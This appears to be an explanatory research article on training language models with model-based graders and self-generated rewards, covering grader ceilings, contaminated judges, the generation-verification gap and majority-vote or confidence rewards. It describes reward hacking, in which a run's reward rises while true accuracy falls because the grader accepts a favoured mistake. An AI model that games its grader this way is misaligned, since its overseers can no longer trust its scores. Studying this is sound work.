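# Model-based grading and self-generated rewards: does the limit on a model's capability move from the generator to the grader?

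## What does it mean for a grader to limit what a model can learn?

In model-based grading, a language model scores a language model's answers. Developers can then use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This stage comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. In mathematics and programming, a reward can come from an answer key or from running the code. Medical advice and legal analysis rarely have an answer key, and people are too slow and expensive to mark every answer in a training run, so developers have given much of the marking to models.

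The generator is the model being trained (the "policy" in reinforcement learning). The grader is whatever turns the generator's answers into rewards, whether that is a program, an answer key, another model or the generator itself. When a training run stops improving, the cause may be the generator or the grader, and each needs a different fix.

### One step of training

Suppose a coat costs £50, and its price rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent. What does it cost now? The right answer is £48, because the fall applies to £60, but the tempting wrong answer is £50.

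Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, divide a training step into four parts, using a common algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator samples a group of answers to the prompt. The grader gives each answer a reward. The training code then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, updating the model's weights raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If an answer key supplies the rewards and two of eight answers give the correct £48, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

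Only differences in reward within the group matter. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) makes this point about judges, which are language models that act as graders: when the sampled answers do not differ in quality, the training signal disappears, however good the judge is.

Many recipes also hold the model near its starting point with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

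average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current model and π₀ the starting one. The KL term is the average, over the current model's own answers, of the logarithm of new probability over old. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model puts weight on answers that the starting model seldom gave. The number β sets the price of moving. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *VeriFine*, use this objective to train a driving model on a judge's scores. Other recipes do without it: Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained with no effective KL penalty.

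The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(reward/β). With β at 0.5, an answer with reward 1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an answer with reward 0. If only one answer earns the reward and it began at 10 per cent, its probability rises to about 45 per cent. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong answer that the grader accepts gains the same factor as a right one.

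### Where the reward comes from

Graders differ in the information they have that the generator lacks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses three broad classes: rules, learned models and self-reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts graders more finely, by the evidence behind each score. That principle is more useful here and gives six sources of evidence.

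| Source of the reward | What the score rests on | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or program | A stored answer, unit tests, a proof checker | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form; passes code that the tests do not cover |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | People's past choices between answers | Misjudges answers unlike those that people compared |
| Separate judge | Another model's assessment, often against a rubric | Gives credit to plausible wrong answers |
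| Generator as its own judge | The same weights, prompted to mark | Favours its own output |
| Agreement among samples | The most common answer in the group | Rewards a common mistake |
| Generator's own confidence | The probabilities it assigns to its output | Rewards a confident mistake |

The last two sources use no information from outside the model. The simplest agreement method treats the most frequent answer in a group as correct. If five of eight samples say £50 and three say £48, the five get the reward. Confidence rewards are calculated from the model's probabilities, for instance by using the log-probability of its own answer as the reward. Yang and colleagues point out that a high value means the answer is probable under the model, which does not establish that it is correct.

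Judges fall in between, and much depends on the information they get. A judge that gets the correct answer mostly has to check whether the candidate answer matches it. A reference-free judge gets only the question and the candidate answer, so its verdict has to come from what it learned in its own training.

Two numbers describe any grader that says yes or no. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a fraction *a* of the generator's answers are right, the average reward in the training log is

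true-positive rate × *a* + false-positive rate × (1 − *a*)

If a generator is right half the time, a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones will report an accuracy of 57.5%. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language-model judges tend to over-credit wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. For example, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a checker that compares strings can reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has (6 − e²)/6e², although the two are equal. Lu and colleagues add that even with a correct key, a grader can accept a solution that reaches the right final answer by faulty reasoning.

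Both rates depend on which answers the grader is scoring, and training changes those answers. Pan and colleagues describe how, as the generator changes, a learned reward model has to score text that is less and less like anything in its own training data.

Large developers already use the fourth source in the table. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters, describes keeping rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models, which output a single number, with the generator itself. The same model answers and grades the answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from only a small set of human annotations, though this is the company's assessment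 of its own system.

### Two ceilings in a training log

For a given training recipe and budget, the generator ceiling is the level at which training stops improving the generator even with a gold reward, meaning a reward computed from the truth. The grader ceiling is a lower level, at which training stops improving the generator because the grader's reward no longer tracks the truth. Lu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between reachability, which is whether the generator can produce a right answer at all, and identifiability, which is whether the grader can recognize that answer as right.

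To tell the two apart, we need to measure the grader's reward, the true accuracy and pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table below follows the coat problem through four imaginary runs. In the last three, the generator begins by answering £48 in 30 per cent of samples, £50 in 50 per cent and something else in 20 per cent. The end points of those three runs come from the exact solution above, with β = 0.1.

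| Run | Grader's reward | True accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key; £48 appears once in 1,000 samples | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Answer key; £48 appears in 30% of samples | 0.30 → 1.00 | 30% → 100% | 94% → 100% |
| Judge that accepts both £48 and £50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 30% → 37.5% | 94% → 98% |
| Judge that accepts £50 always and £48 nine times in ten | 0.77 → 0.98 | 30% → 18% | 94% → 80% |

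The first run has hit a generator ceiling. Reward and accuracy agree, as they must under an answer key, but a group of eight attempts includes a right answer only about once in 125 visits to the problem. The ceiling is partly due to the limited number of attempts, since a run that visits the problem ten times will probably never produce a right answer to reward.

The third run shows a grader ceiling. Accuracy has stuck at 37.5 per cent because £48 and £50 earn the same reward and keep their original ratio of three to five. The reward is already at its maximum, so further training on it can't raise accuracy. Pass@8 shows that the generator can produce the right answer, since nearly every group of eight contains it, and the second run shows that an answer key would take the same generator to 100 per cent. In the fourth run the judge slightly favours the mistake, so training raises the reward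 while lowering accuracy, a pattern known as reward hacking.

Similar gaps occur in real logs, though these are noisier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on short Python problems and scored every version of it with real unit tests. Its score started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.900 when it was trained on the true test results. When a model with 30 billion parameters predicted the test results instead, the peak was 0.871, and with a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 0.704. The lower peak with the small judge is what would be expected if the grader set a ceiling, but each judge had only a single run, and the comparison does not isolate which of the judge's errors lowered the score. In the same study, when the experimenters inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 40 per cent of groups, the share of problems solved on one attempt fell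 from 0.814 to 0.756, while the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) matched that of the clean run. The generator still produced correct programs among its samples but was less likely to produce one on the first attempt.

Most training runs that rely on a judge do so because no answer key exists, so they have no direct measure of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore hold out a small, expert-checked set of driving scenes. They compare the change in the judge's reward with the change in performance on that set, and they treat a large gap, together with a plateau in performance, as a sign that the judge has become the bottleneck. A second judge with access to human annotations scores performance on that set, so the check is more reliable than the reward but can still be wrong.

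### Contaminated graders

In the third run, the judge accepted exactly the mistake that the generator made most often. That match could come from bad luck or a common origin. A grader is contaminated if its errors depend statistically on the generator's because the two share data, weights or model-written training text. The match alone does not prove contamination, since many people make the same mistake on the coat problem. A low false-positive rate does not rule it out either, because a judge might accept only 5 per cent of all wrong answers and still accept nearly every answer of £50, which is the answer this generator produces.

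Contamination can arise in three ways. Two models from different companies may have learned the same misconceptions from largely the same web pages. The grader may share the generator's weights, as in DeepSeek-V4. Or one model may have written text that trained the other. Pan and colleagues describe a reward model that first learned to reproduce GPT-4's written feedback token by token. If it graded a generator that also trained on GPT-4's output, both would have learned from GPT-4. This third kind of contamination can also occur in pretraining. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) cites FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered with a classifier that had learned from annotations by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Any generator and grader that both pretrain on that corpus learn from text selected using the same model's judgments of quality, even if different companies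 built them.

Grader contamination is different from benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and the model scores better than its ability warrants. Benchmark contamination distorts the measurement but not the rewards, and new test questions fix it. A contaminated grader distorts the rewards and so changes what the generator learns, even if every test question is new.

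### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim that graders limit generators is that no generator can become more skilled than the grader that trained it. Zhou and colleagues come close to this when they write that feedback grows less accurate once the generator nears or passes the judge's "effective verification boundary". The weak form is that training stops at a point determined by the wrong answers the grader accepts, whatever the grader's overall skill.

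Testing the strong form requires training the same generator under graders of different skill and measuring the results against ground truth. A single generator that reliably scored higher than its grader on the same measure would refute the strong form. The result depends on how "skill" is defined, because a model may recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. The generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy gained by reweighting a generator's answers according to a grader's scores, depends on that difference. Testing the weak form requires holding the grader's error rate constant while varying which answers it misjudges.

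Two graders can agree equally well with a reference and still produce very different trained models. In their study of rubric-graded medical, legal and financial tasks, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues measured how well each candidate grader agreed with three frontier models, using F₁, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of acceptances that are correct. Two graders scored about 0.76 on the medical tasks. Training with one of them, Google's open model Gemma 4 26B, produced one of the strongest versions of Qwen3 8B. The other grader was Qwen3 8B itself, and training on its own grades left it worse than the untrained model. Average agreement cannot explain this difference. The weights that Qwen3 8B shared with the model it graded might explain it, but the two graders also differ in other ways, and the study does not establish the cause. The frontier models used as the reference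 may also be biased.

The Python experiments are closer to a controlled test. At a fixed rate of 10 per cent, inverting the results of a whole group gave a best score of 0.891 (six runs), against 0.854 (two runs) for flipping individual test results independently, although the expected reward for a given program was the same. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so a tenth of the groups train the model in the wrong direction and, on average, 80 per cent of the correct signal remains. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye redrew these errors each time a problem came up, and they note that such noise does not model a grader's persistent blind spots. A judge that accepts £50 for the coat will accept it every time, so more training reinforces the mistake.

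## Where could improvement come from if the grader learned from the same data?

Models that train on their own grades often improve, at least for a few rounds, even though a grader that learned from the same web pages as the generator has no source of facts that the generator lacked. A theorem about information explains the limits of such training, while most of the improvement is possible because computation is limited.

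### What a closed loop cannot add

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that if B depends on X only through A, then I(B; X) can't exceed I(A; X). Here I(A; X) is the mutual information between A and X, which measures how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about X, on average. For example, we can't learn more about a city's streets from a photocopy of a map than from the map itself.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. Let X be whatever the model is supposed to learn, and let Pₜ be its weights after round t. In each round the model generates data from Pₜ, and training turns the old weights and the new data into Pₜ₊₁. Suppose that neither step uses any signal about X beyond what Pₜ contains, and that the random numbers used in sampling have nothing to do with X. Then

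I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

whatever the training algorithm. The premise does all the work here, and Wang and colleagues point out that external data or a check against the truth would break it. Many loops that go by the name of self-improvement do break it. The definition that Yang and colleagues use in their survey, for instance, requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, and it allows teacher models and outside verifiers.

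What about a separate judge? *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) counts a fixed verifier as an outside signal, provided that it is independent of the model's current state. That is reasonable from the generator's side, since the judge may have picked up things that the generator missed. But suppose that the generator and the judge both learned from the same body of data D, and that nothing else about X enters the loop. Everything that happens afterwards depends on X only through D, so the same inequality gives

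I(Pₜ; X) ≤ I(D; X)

for every round. The generator can gain what the judge extracted from D and it did not. It can't get past what D contained. This is a looser limit than the one for a model on its own, and possibly a distant one, because no model absorbs everything in its training data.

It also matters that the grader's criteria stay fixed. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a judge that had to infer the marking rubric from a conversation, with no correct rubric to compare against. Its verdicts got worse during training even though the experimenters kept the answers it was marking the same. The judge's criteria had drifted, and nothing in the loop could correct them.

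The inequality limits information, which is different from accuracy. A model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong holds as much information about the answers as a perfect one, because swapping "yes" and "no" recovers them all. Accuracy can therefore rise in a closed loop while information stays level or falls. The inequality also doesn't predict when a run will stall or whether it will then decline. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds with a method in which one copy of the model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. Held-out accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and had fallen to 29.2% by round 15. The inequality doesn't explain this decline because, according to their appendix, the checker in this run compared answers with the ground truth, which by their own account opens the loop.

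### Turning slow computation into fast answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that self-improvement is "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". A model may contain knowledge that it does not readily turn into an answer. In the coat problem, a generator that answers £50 half the time may still work out, when it checks that answer line by line, that the fall is £12 and the price is £48. Training on the answers that pass the check makes £48 the likely first response. The model has learned no new fact about percentages, but it now needs one sample to reach £48 instead of several samples and a check on each. Huang and colleagues call this amortising the cost of inference.

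The reply assumes that checking is easier than producing. Complexity theory offers some support, since for many problems verifying a proposed solution takes far less work than finding one. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. Finding the single most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, whereas computing the probability of a given response is easy. Because this result concerns the worst case, and probable responses rather than correct ones, it doesn't tell us whether a particular model can check a particular legal argument. (The next section discusses how far a model's own confidence indicates correctness.) The method also needs what Huang and colleagues call coverage, which means that the starting model must give good responses often enough for sampling to find them, although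 they show that a reinforcement-learning method with deliberate exploration can relax this requirement.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to the measure itself, because standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so knowing the rules leaves nothing to learn. But AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without training on human games, so any account on which its network learned almost nothing is incomplete.

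Their alternative, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Roughly, it is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget. Computation can increase epiplexity, which is why synthetic data can be worth training on. Finzi and colleagues caution that it measures how much structure a model takes in, whether or not that structure helps with a given task. It also doesn't measure truth, so a consistent body of false statements could have plenty of structure.

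The two positions are compatible. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) combines them: processing cannot add information about an outside mechanism beyond what the inputs held, but more computation can improve access to that information. Which of the two matters in practice depends on the question. If a question gives the numbers needed to work out the final price of a coat, a model can get better at answering it by computing. But grading its own answers can't tell the model the price of an actual coat in a shop in Leeds if the training data never recorded it. Medical questions often involve both. The dose for a 20-kilogram child can be calculated from the dose per kilogram, but only a trial could have established that the drug works.

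### Rules and proof checkers

A program that implements the rules decided who had won each of AlphaZero's training games, regardless of how the network evaluated the position, so the training wasn't a closed loop in Wang and colleagues' sense. A network that overvalues its queen loses games as a result, and training on those losses corrects the mistake. A proof checker serves the same purpose in mathematics, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, however persuasive a wrong step looks.

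In both cases the outside information is perhaps a few pages of rules, but the program applies it to every new game or proof. The weights after each round therefore depend on X through the rules as well as through the previous weights, so the inequality's bound on the network alone no longer holds.

A language model with the rules of chess in its training data is not a substitute for a program that is sure to execute them correctly. The model may misapply the rules, possibly in the same positions as the generator. But a program can verify only a narrow set of things. A proof checker, for example, can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant to ask.

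### The generation-verification gap

For tasks with no such program, whether models really do check better than they produce is an empirical matter. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the standard way of measuring it. Let J(f) be the average true score of a generator f, which for mathematics is its accuracy. A grader g scores f's answers. We then multiply the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The generation-verification gap is

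gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

The weight can be 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, which amounts to filtering. It can also be exp(score/β), which gives the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. A positive gap means right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones among the answers f gives. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement. The generator's answers must vary in quality, the grader's scores must carry information about which answers are better, and the training update must reproduce the reweighted distribution. If the update does so to within ε, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

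Separating the gap from the update avoids the common error of treating every gain in score after training as self-improvement. In one experiment, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved more in the first round than the gap could explain. The extra improvement came from fine-tuning, which had taught them to write the final answer in the format that the scoring script expected.

The main experiments used base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. For each prompt, the experimenters drew 128 responses and asked the grader for one verdict on each. They tried several ways of asking, such as a choice between "correct" and "incorrect", a written justification followed by a score, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers. The table gives some results for models grading their own work. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems,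 and Natural Questions is a set of trivia questions.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +3.6 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | +0.3 |
| 4×4 sudoku | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4×4 sudoku | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, because their gap was zero or negative with nearly every prompt. This fits Qwen-1.5 0.5B well, but it fits less well for two other models they name, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. In the full results, these had gaps of up to 4.6 and 2.3 points, respectively, with the "correct or incorrect" question. A small model's ability to check its own work seems to depend a good deal on the prompt.

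Among larger models, the plain gap does not grow steadily with size, partly because an accurate model has less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gain on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. With some grading prompts, this relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. When they paired different models, the gap rose with the size of the grader and fell with the size of the generator, presumably because a stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. A fixed grader would then help less as its generator improved.

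The sudoku result shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but hard for a model to check. Anyone can check a completed 4×4 grid by looking for repeated digits, but only the largest models had a substantial gap. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included plenty of graded mathematics but very little graded sudoku. On trivia, they found almost no gap at any model size. Their explanation is that checking adds nothing because the fact either was in the model's training data or wasn't.

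They also repeated the cycle of generating, grading and training. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. But pass@k fell for large k, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it had occasionally solved before. To find out why, they ran the 7-billion-parameter model again with other graders. When they graded against the correct answers, pass@k did not fall. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the grader, it still fell, because on some questions the generator settled on a wrong answer that the grader accepted. This is fairly direct evidence that the grader caused the loss of variety, though only for one generator on one task.

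### Selecting answers and recognising facts in 2026

Song and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, ran a related test on newer models, using 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are integers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight samples on 54.7% of the problems. When it had to choose one of the eight using its own judgement, it chose a correct answer on 41.9%. Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the available headroom. If headroom means the difference between single-sample accuracy and 54.7%, single-sample accuracy was about 35%, and the model's judgement added roughly 7 percentage points of a possible 20. The generation-verification gap is therefore positive, but the model misses most of the possible gain. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

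Jain draws two further conclusions that need more support. One is that the shortfall widens as models become more capable, but Jain compared only two models. The other is that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. A stronger verifier improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse than the generator's own choice, but on 86 problems those differences amount to three problems and two. Both are in the same direction as Song and colleagues' results with mixed pairs, which rest on far more data. Jain also calls the shortfall a structural ceiling on self-improvement, but the experiment involved no training, so this is an inference from a single round of selection.

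The finding of a near-zero gap on trivia has held up less well. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a made-up cure for a made-up disease. After each pass over the training sentences, they tested whether the model could produce the fact and, separately, whether it could accept the true version and reject a false one. Models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

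GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. The questions were about stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which the web covers in decreasing detail. With very little coverage the models could neither produce nor recognise a fact, and with plenty they could do both. The gap appeared only at levels of coverage in between, where they could recognise a fact but not produce it.

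This contradicts Song and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had models sort their own answers. A model that recognises the made-up cure but never names it gives the grader no right answer to reward. Self-training therefore can't use that knowledge, even though it is in the weights. The same model might still be useful as a grader for a generator that sometimes names the cure.

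Davidson and colleagues also rewrote the training sentences partway through to give a fact a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A grader that behaved this way would consistently approve the outdated answer.

### One pair of error rates, three limits

The harm a false positive does depends on whether it recurs. Suppose a generator is right 40 per cent of the time, and its grader accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 of all answers, and the accepted wrong ones 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, so accuracy among accepted answers is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. Now suppose training makes the generator reproduce the distribution of accepted answers exactly, and we filter its new answers with the same grader. The table gives the accuracy after each round under three assumptions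 about the grader's errors.

| Grader's errors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random on every look | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Fixed to particular answers | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| False positives fixed, false negatives random | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0 |

If the errors are random, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.80/0.30, and accuracy climbs towards 1. If they are fixed, every answer that survives the first round survives all the others, so the gap is zero from then on, even though more than a third of the answers are wrong. In the last row, the grader rejects a fifth of the remaining right answers each round, but none of the wrong answers it has already accepted. By round six the generator is worse than when it started. Reinforcement learning would have the same result, as it did with the judge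 that slightly favoured £50 for the coat.

Measuring the grader on the starting generator's answers would give 80 per cent and 30 per cent in all three cases. Measuring it again after one round of training would distinguish them. Where the false positives are fixed, the false-positive rate on the new answers is 100 per cent, because the grader hasn't changed and the only wrong answers the generator still produces are ones the grader accepts.

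None of this conflicts with the data-processing inequality. In the first row, the grader had all the necessary information from the start. It accepts any right answer with probability 0.8 and any wrong one with probability 0.3, so asking it to grade the same answer a hundred times would show whether the answer was right. Repeated training has much the same effect. If the grader makes the same error every time, asking it again adds no information.

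Real graders seem closer to the fixed case. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models grade each of eight responses to a question 64 times, and the larger models gave most responses nearly the same verdict every time. However, this test only covers repeated grading of the same text. Two differently worded solutions that both end in £50 might get different verdicts, in which case some of the errors would average out over a training run. Fixed errors would explain why the gap disappeared within two or three rounds, but so would a generator that had stopped varying its answers. The mixed case in the last row could arise if a judge always accepted a popular misconception and sometimes rejected correct answers because of their wording. I know of no measurement of how common that is.

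### Predicting where a run will stop

If the gap drives improvement and shrinks as the model improves, we should be able to forecast the model's final level from the first few rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

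Their model tracks two quantities. Solver uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to an answer it samples. Verifier uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same average for an answer that the model selects from 16 samples. The selection drops samples to which the model itself gave a low score and then takes the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. For both quantities, lower is supposed to be better. With G = Uₛ − Uᵥ for the gap and t for the number of training epochs, the equations are

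dUₛ/dt = −αE

dUᵥ/dt = −βE

E = kG − b

where α is larger than β, so that the solver improves faster than the verifier. E is a driving force that weakens as the gap closes. Sun and colleagues borrowed the form of these equations from the idea of potential energy in physics and did not derive them from the training algorithm. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for G alone, and its solution decays exponentially. The solver's uncertainty then settles at

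Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − [α/(α − β)] × (G(0) − b/k)

As an invented example, suppose the solver starts at 100, the verifier starts at 80, and α is twice β. If b is zero, the solver falls by 40 and the verifier by 20, so both end at 60. If b/k is 5, training stalls at a gap of 5, with the solver at 70 and the verifier at 65.

The formula implies that a better initial verifier leads to a better final solver, but also that a worse initial solver with the same verifier ends up better. If the solver starts at 110 instead of 100, with b at zero, it finishes at 50 instead of 60. This may explain why the main text and the appendix give different values for the effect of a wider initial gap. The main text's value, −β/(α − β), is correct if the gap widens because the solver is worse, and the appendix's value, −α/(α − β), is correct if it widens because the verifier is better. I doubt that a weaker starting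 model would finish stronger in practice, so I would be wary of using the equations to compare models.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training for several small models and report that the fits explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. In one of these runs, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. A good fit shows that uncertainty was levelling off and gives an estimate of where it would settle for that model and recipe. It doesn't show that the gap caused the levelling off, because many processes approach a plateau exponentially. A test of the forecast would fit the curve to the early epochs only and compare its predictions with the later ones. The way the model selects answers is also a problem, because picking the least uncertain of the accepted samples tends to make Uᵥ lower than Uₛ even if the scores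 are worthless.

Most importantly, the curve describes the model's confidence, which can differ from its accuracy. For most combinations of model and task, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations stronger than −0.8, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH the correlation was about +0.17. With one way of asking for verdicts, accuracy and uncertainty fell together after several epochs in both Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models were learning from wrong answers they were confident in. A forecast based on the uncertainty curve would have predicted good final accuracy while the model was getting worse. The curve also can't describe a rise followed by a fall, which Wang and colleagues saw in accuracy over 15 rounds.

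Sun and colleagues also added outside information by replacing a limited number of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-training alone, this raised MATH scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and it made little difference whether the outside answers came early or late in the run. On GSM8K, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.8. Both small models had already reached nearly 89% on GSM8K by training on their own answers, and DeepSeek-V3 itself scored only 91%, so there was little room for its answers to help.

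## How far does a model get when its own agreement or confidence is the reward?

Training can reward a model for agreement among its samples or for reducing the uncertainty that Sun and colleagues tracked. On mathematics problems, both rewards tend to raise accuracy at first, but in long runs on large problem sets the gains usually disappear, and accuracy can fall almost to zero.

### Votes and confidence

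Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question 64 times, and each sample y earns

reward(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0

Training then uses 32 of the 64 samples. TTRL is short for test-time reinforcement learning, so called because the model trains on a benchmark's questions, without their answers, before it is evaluated on them.

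The other family rewards confidence. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several versions, one of which is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the sample:

reward(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token and |y| is the number of tokens. The reward is always negative, and it gets closer to zero as the model assigns a higher probability to each token it writes. Other versions reward low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens.

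Voting can produce large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. It started barely above the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so voting on its answers gave it little to learn from. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) notes that even random rewards help some base models, so part of the gain in mathematics may not come from voting.

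### Sharpening what the model already prefers

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training sharpening, because it moves probability onto the responses that the model already rates highest. Their simplest self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model. Putting that reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

π₀(y) × exp(log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

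before rescaling. With β at 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If we treat each answer to the coat problem as a single response, £50 rises from 50 per cent to 66, £48 falls from 30 to 24, and a third answer roughly halves from 20.

Sharpening therefore helps only if the model tends to be more confident in correct responses than in wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested this without training, by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones on average, though individual problems like the coat can still be exceptions.

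Voting and log-probability can also rank answers differently. A vote counts all the solutions that reach the same answer together, while log-probability scores each solution separately. If the model can reach £48 through many differently worded solutions but always reaches £50 with the same wording, £48 may win the vote while £50 gets the higher confidence reward.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

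Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Every response with that answer earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0, so the exact solution multiplies the former by e^(1/β), leaves the latter alone and rescales. He and colleagues write the result as

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

They then repeat the step, starting from the updated model. The table shows this with β = 1 for a problem where the majority answer starts at 40 per cent and the runner-up at 30.

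| Step | Probability of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the runner-up is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 3% |

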